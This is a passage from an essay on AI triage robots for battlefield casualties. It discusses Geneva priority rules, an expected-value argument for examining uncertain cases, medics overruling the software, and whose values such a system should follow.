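The commander might want the drone pilot treated and back at work, since losing the position could lead to many more deaths. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher described a famous precedent from North Africa in 1943, when soldiers with venereal disease were given scarce penicillin because they could return to combat sooner than the wounded, who went without it.

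The Geneva rule forbids treating the pilot first because he is useful, or the prisoner last because he is an enemy. The same rule should apply to places on an evacuation vehicle, since these men need to reach a surgeon. But it does not clearly settle whether the prisoner or the man with the head wound should go first, because both have urgent medical needs. The commander can still legitimately decide such things as when to send a robot and which route it takes.

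The quiet soldier's case is different because his 35 points are an average of two possibilities. The software estimates a 50% chance that he is bleeding internally. If he is, evacuation raises his chance of survival from 10% to 80%. If he isn't, he will almost certainly survive with or without evacuation.

The medic could examine the third-ranked casualty before she loads the robot. If he is bleeding, he should take the prisoner's place under the greatest-gain rule, which raises the expected number of lives saved from 1.1 to 1.3. If he is not, the number stays at 1.1. If the examination establishes whether he is bleeding, it therefore saves 0.1 more lives on average, before subtracting any lost to the delay. It should go ahead only if the delay would lose fewer than that. Software that showed only a ranking would place him third, and he would be left behind. It would be more useful if it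 advised the medic to examine him first.

People can settle most of this before the radio fails. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a decision from the earlier choice of how to make it, for instance by adopting a rule or delegating to someone. Senior medical officers could choose between helping the worst off and saving the most lives, and lawyers could remove any illegal options. The field commander could decide how long the robot may wait under fire. Engineers and medics could agree on how uncertain the software must be before it requests an examination.

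The medic should be able to overrule the result, because she may know something the sensors missed. If she is unconscious, the other soldiers can follow the agreed rule. Whoever approved the rule should be responsible for it, as a commander is for his orders.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that current agents are severely lacking in their capacity to make moral decisions. Applying a rule that people have chosen in advance requires less of the machine. The robot also needs at least the ability to retrace its outward route, because a vehicle that depends on a remote driver cannot leave while the link is down.

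### Whose values the machine should have

Aligning a triage system to one respected expert can make sense. If engineers combine the answers of several experts who disagree, the system may apply one principle to the first patient and a conflicting one to the next, a pattern that none of the experts would defend. With a single expert, medics can learn what to expect, and engineers can ask her whether the system's decisions reflect her judgment.

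Sensible delegation depends on more than matching values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when it is rational to let an agent decide. A person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she completely defers to the agent's expectations, which is rarely reasonable. For a narrower set of decisions, an agent that knows more can be worth using even if its values differ somewhat from hers. Medics using RoboScout found about twice as many casualties as medics working alone, and casualties must be found before a machine's values can affect their treatment.

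The strongest objection to using one expert is that the patients did not choose her. A medic's bias affects the people she treats, but if an army copied it into every robot, it would affect all the wounded. Her answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what she would do under fire, though the calmer answers could be the better guide. And if alignment makes medics trust a system more, they may be slower to notice when it gets a fact wrong.

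An army would do better to choose the values as an institution, within the law, and publish them. It could ask its soldiers, who are the likely patients, whether evacuation should favour the worst off or save the most lives. Before a battle they could answer with some impartiality, because none of them would know who would be wounded or how badly. The enemy's wounded would not be consulted, so they would have to rely on the law for protection.

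In ordinary medicine, the system should usually follow the patient's values. McVay's presentation suggests that the research could be used for "patient advocate decision support", which could take account of how a patient lives and what she wants from treatment. That works when a patient is choosing between treatments for herself, but in triage patients compete for the same places, and most would understandably choose themselves.
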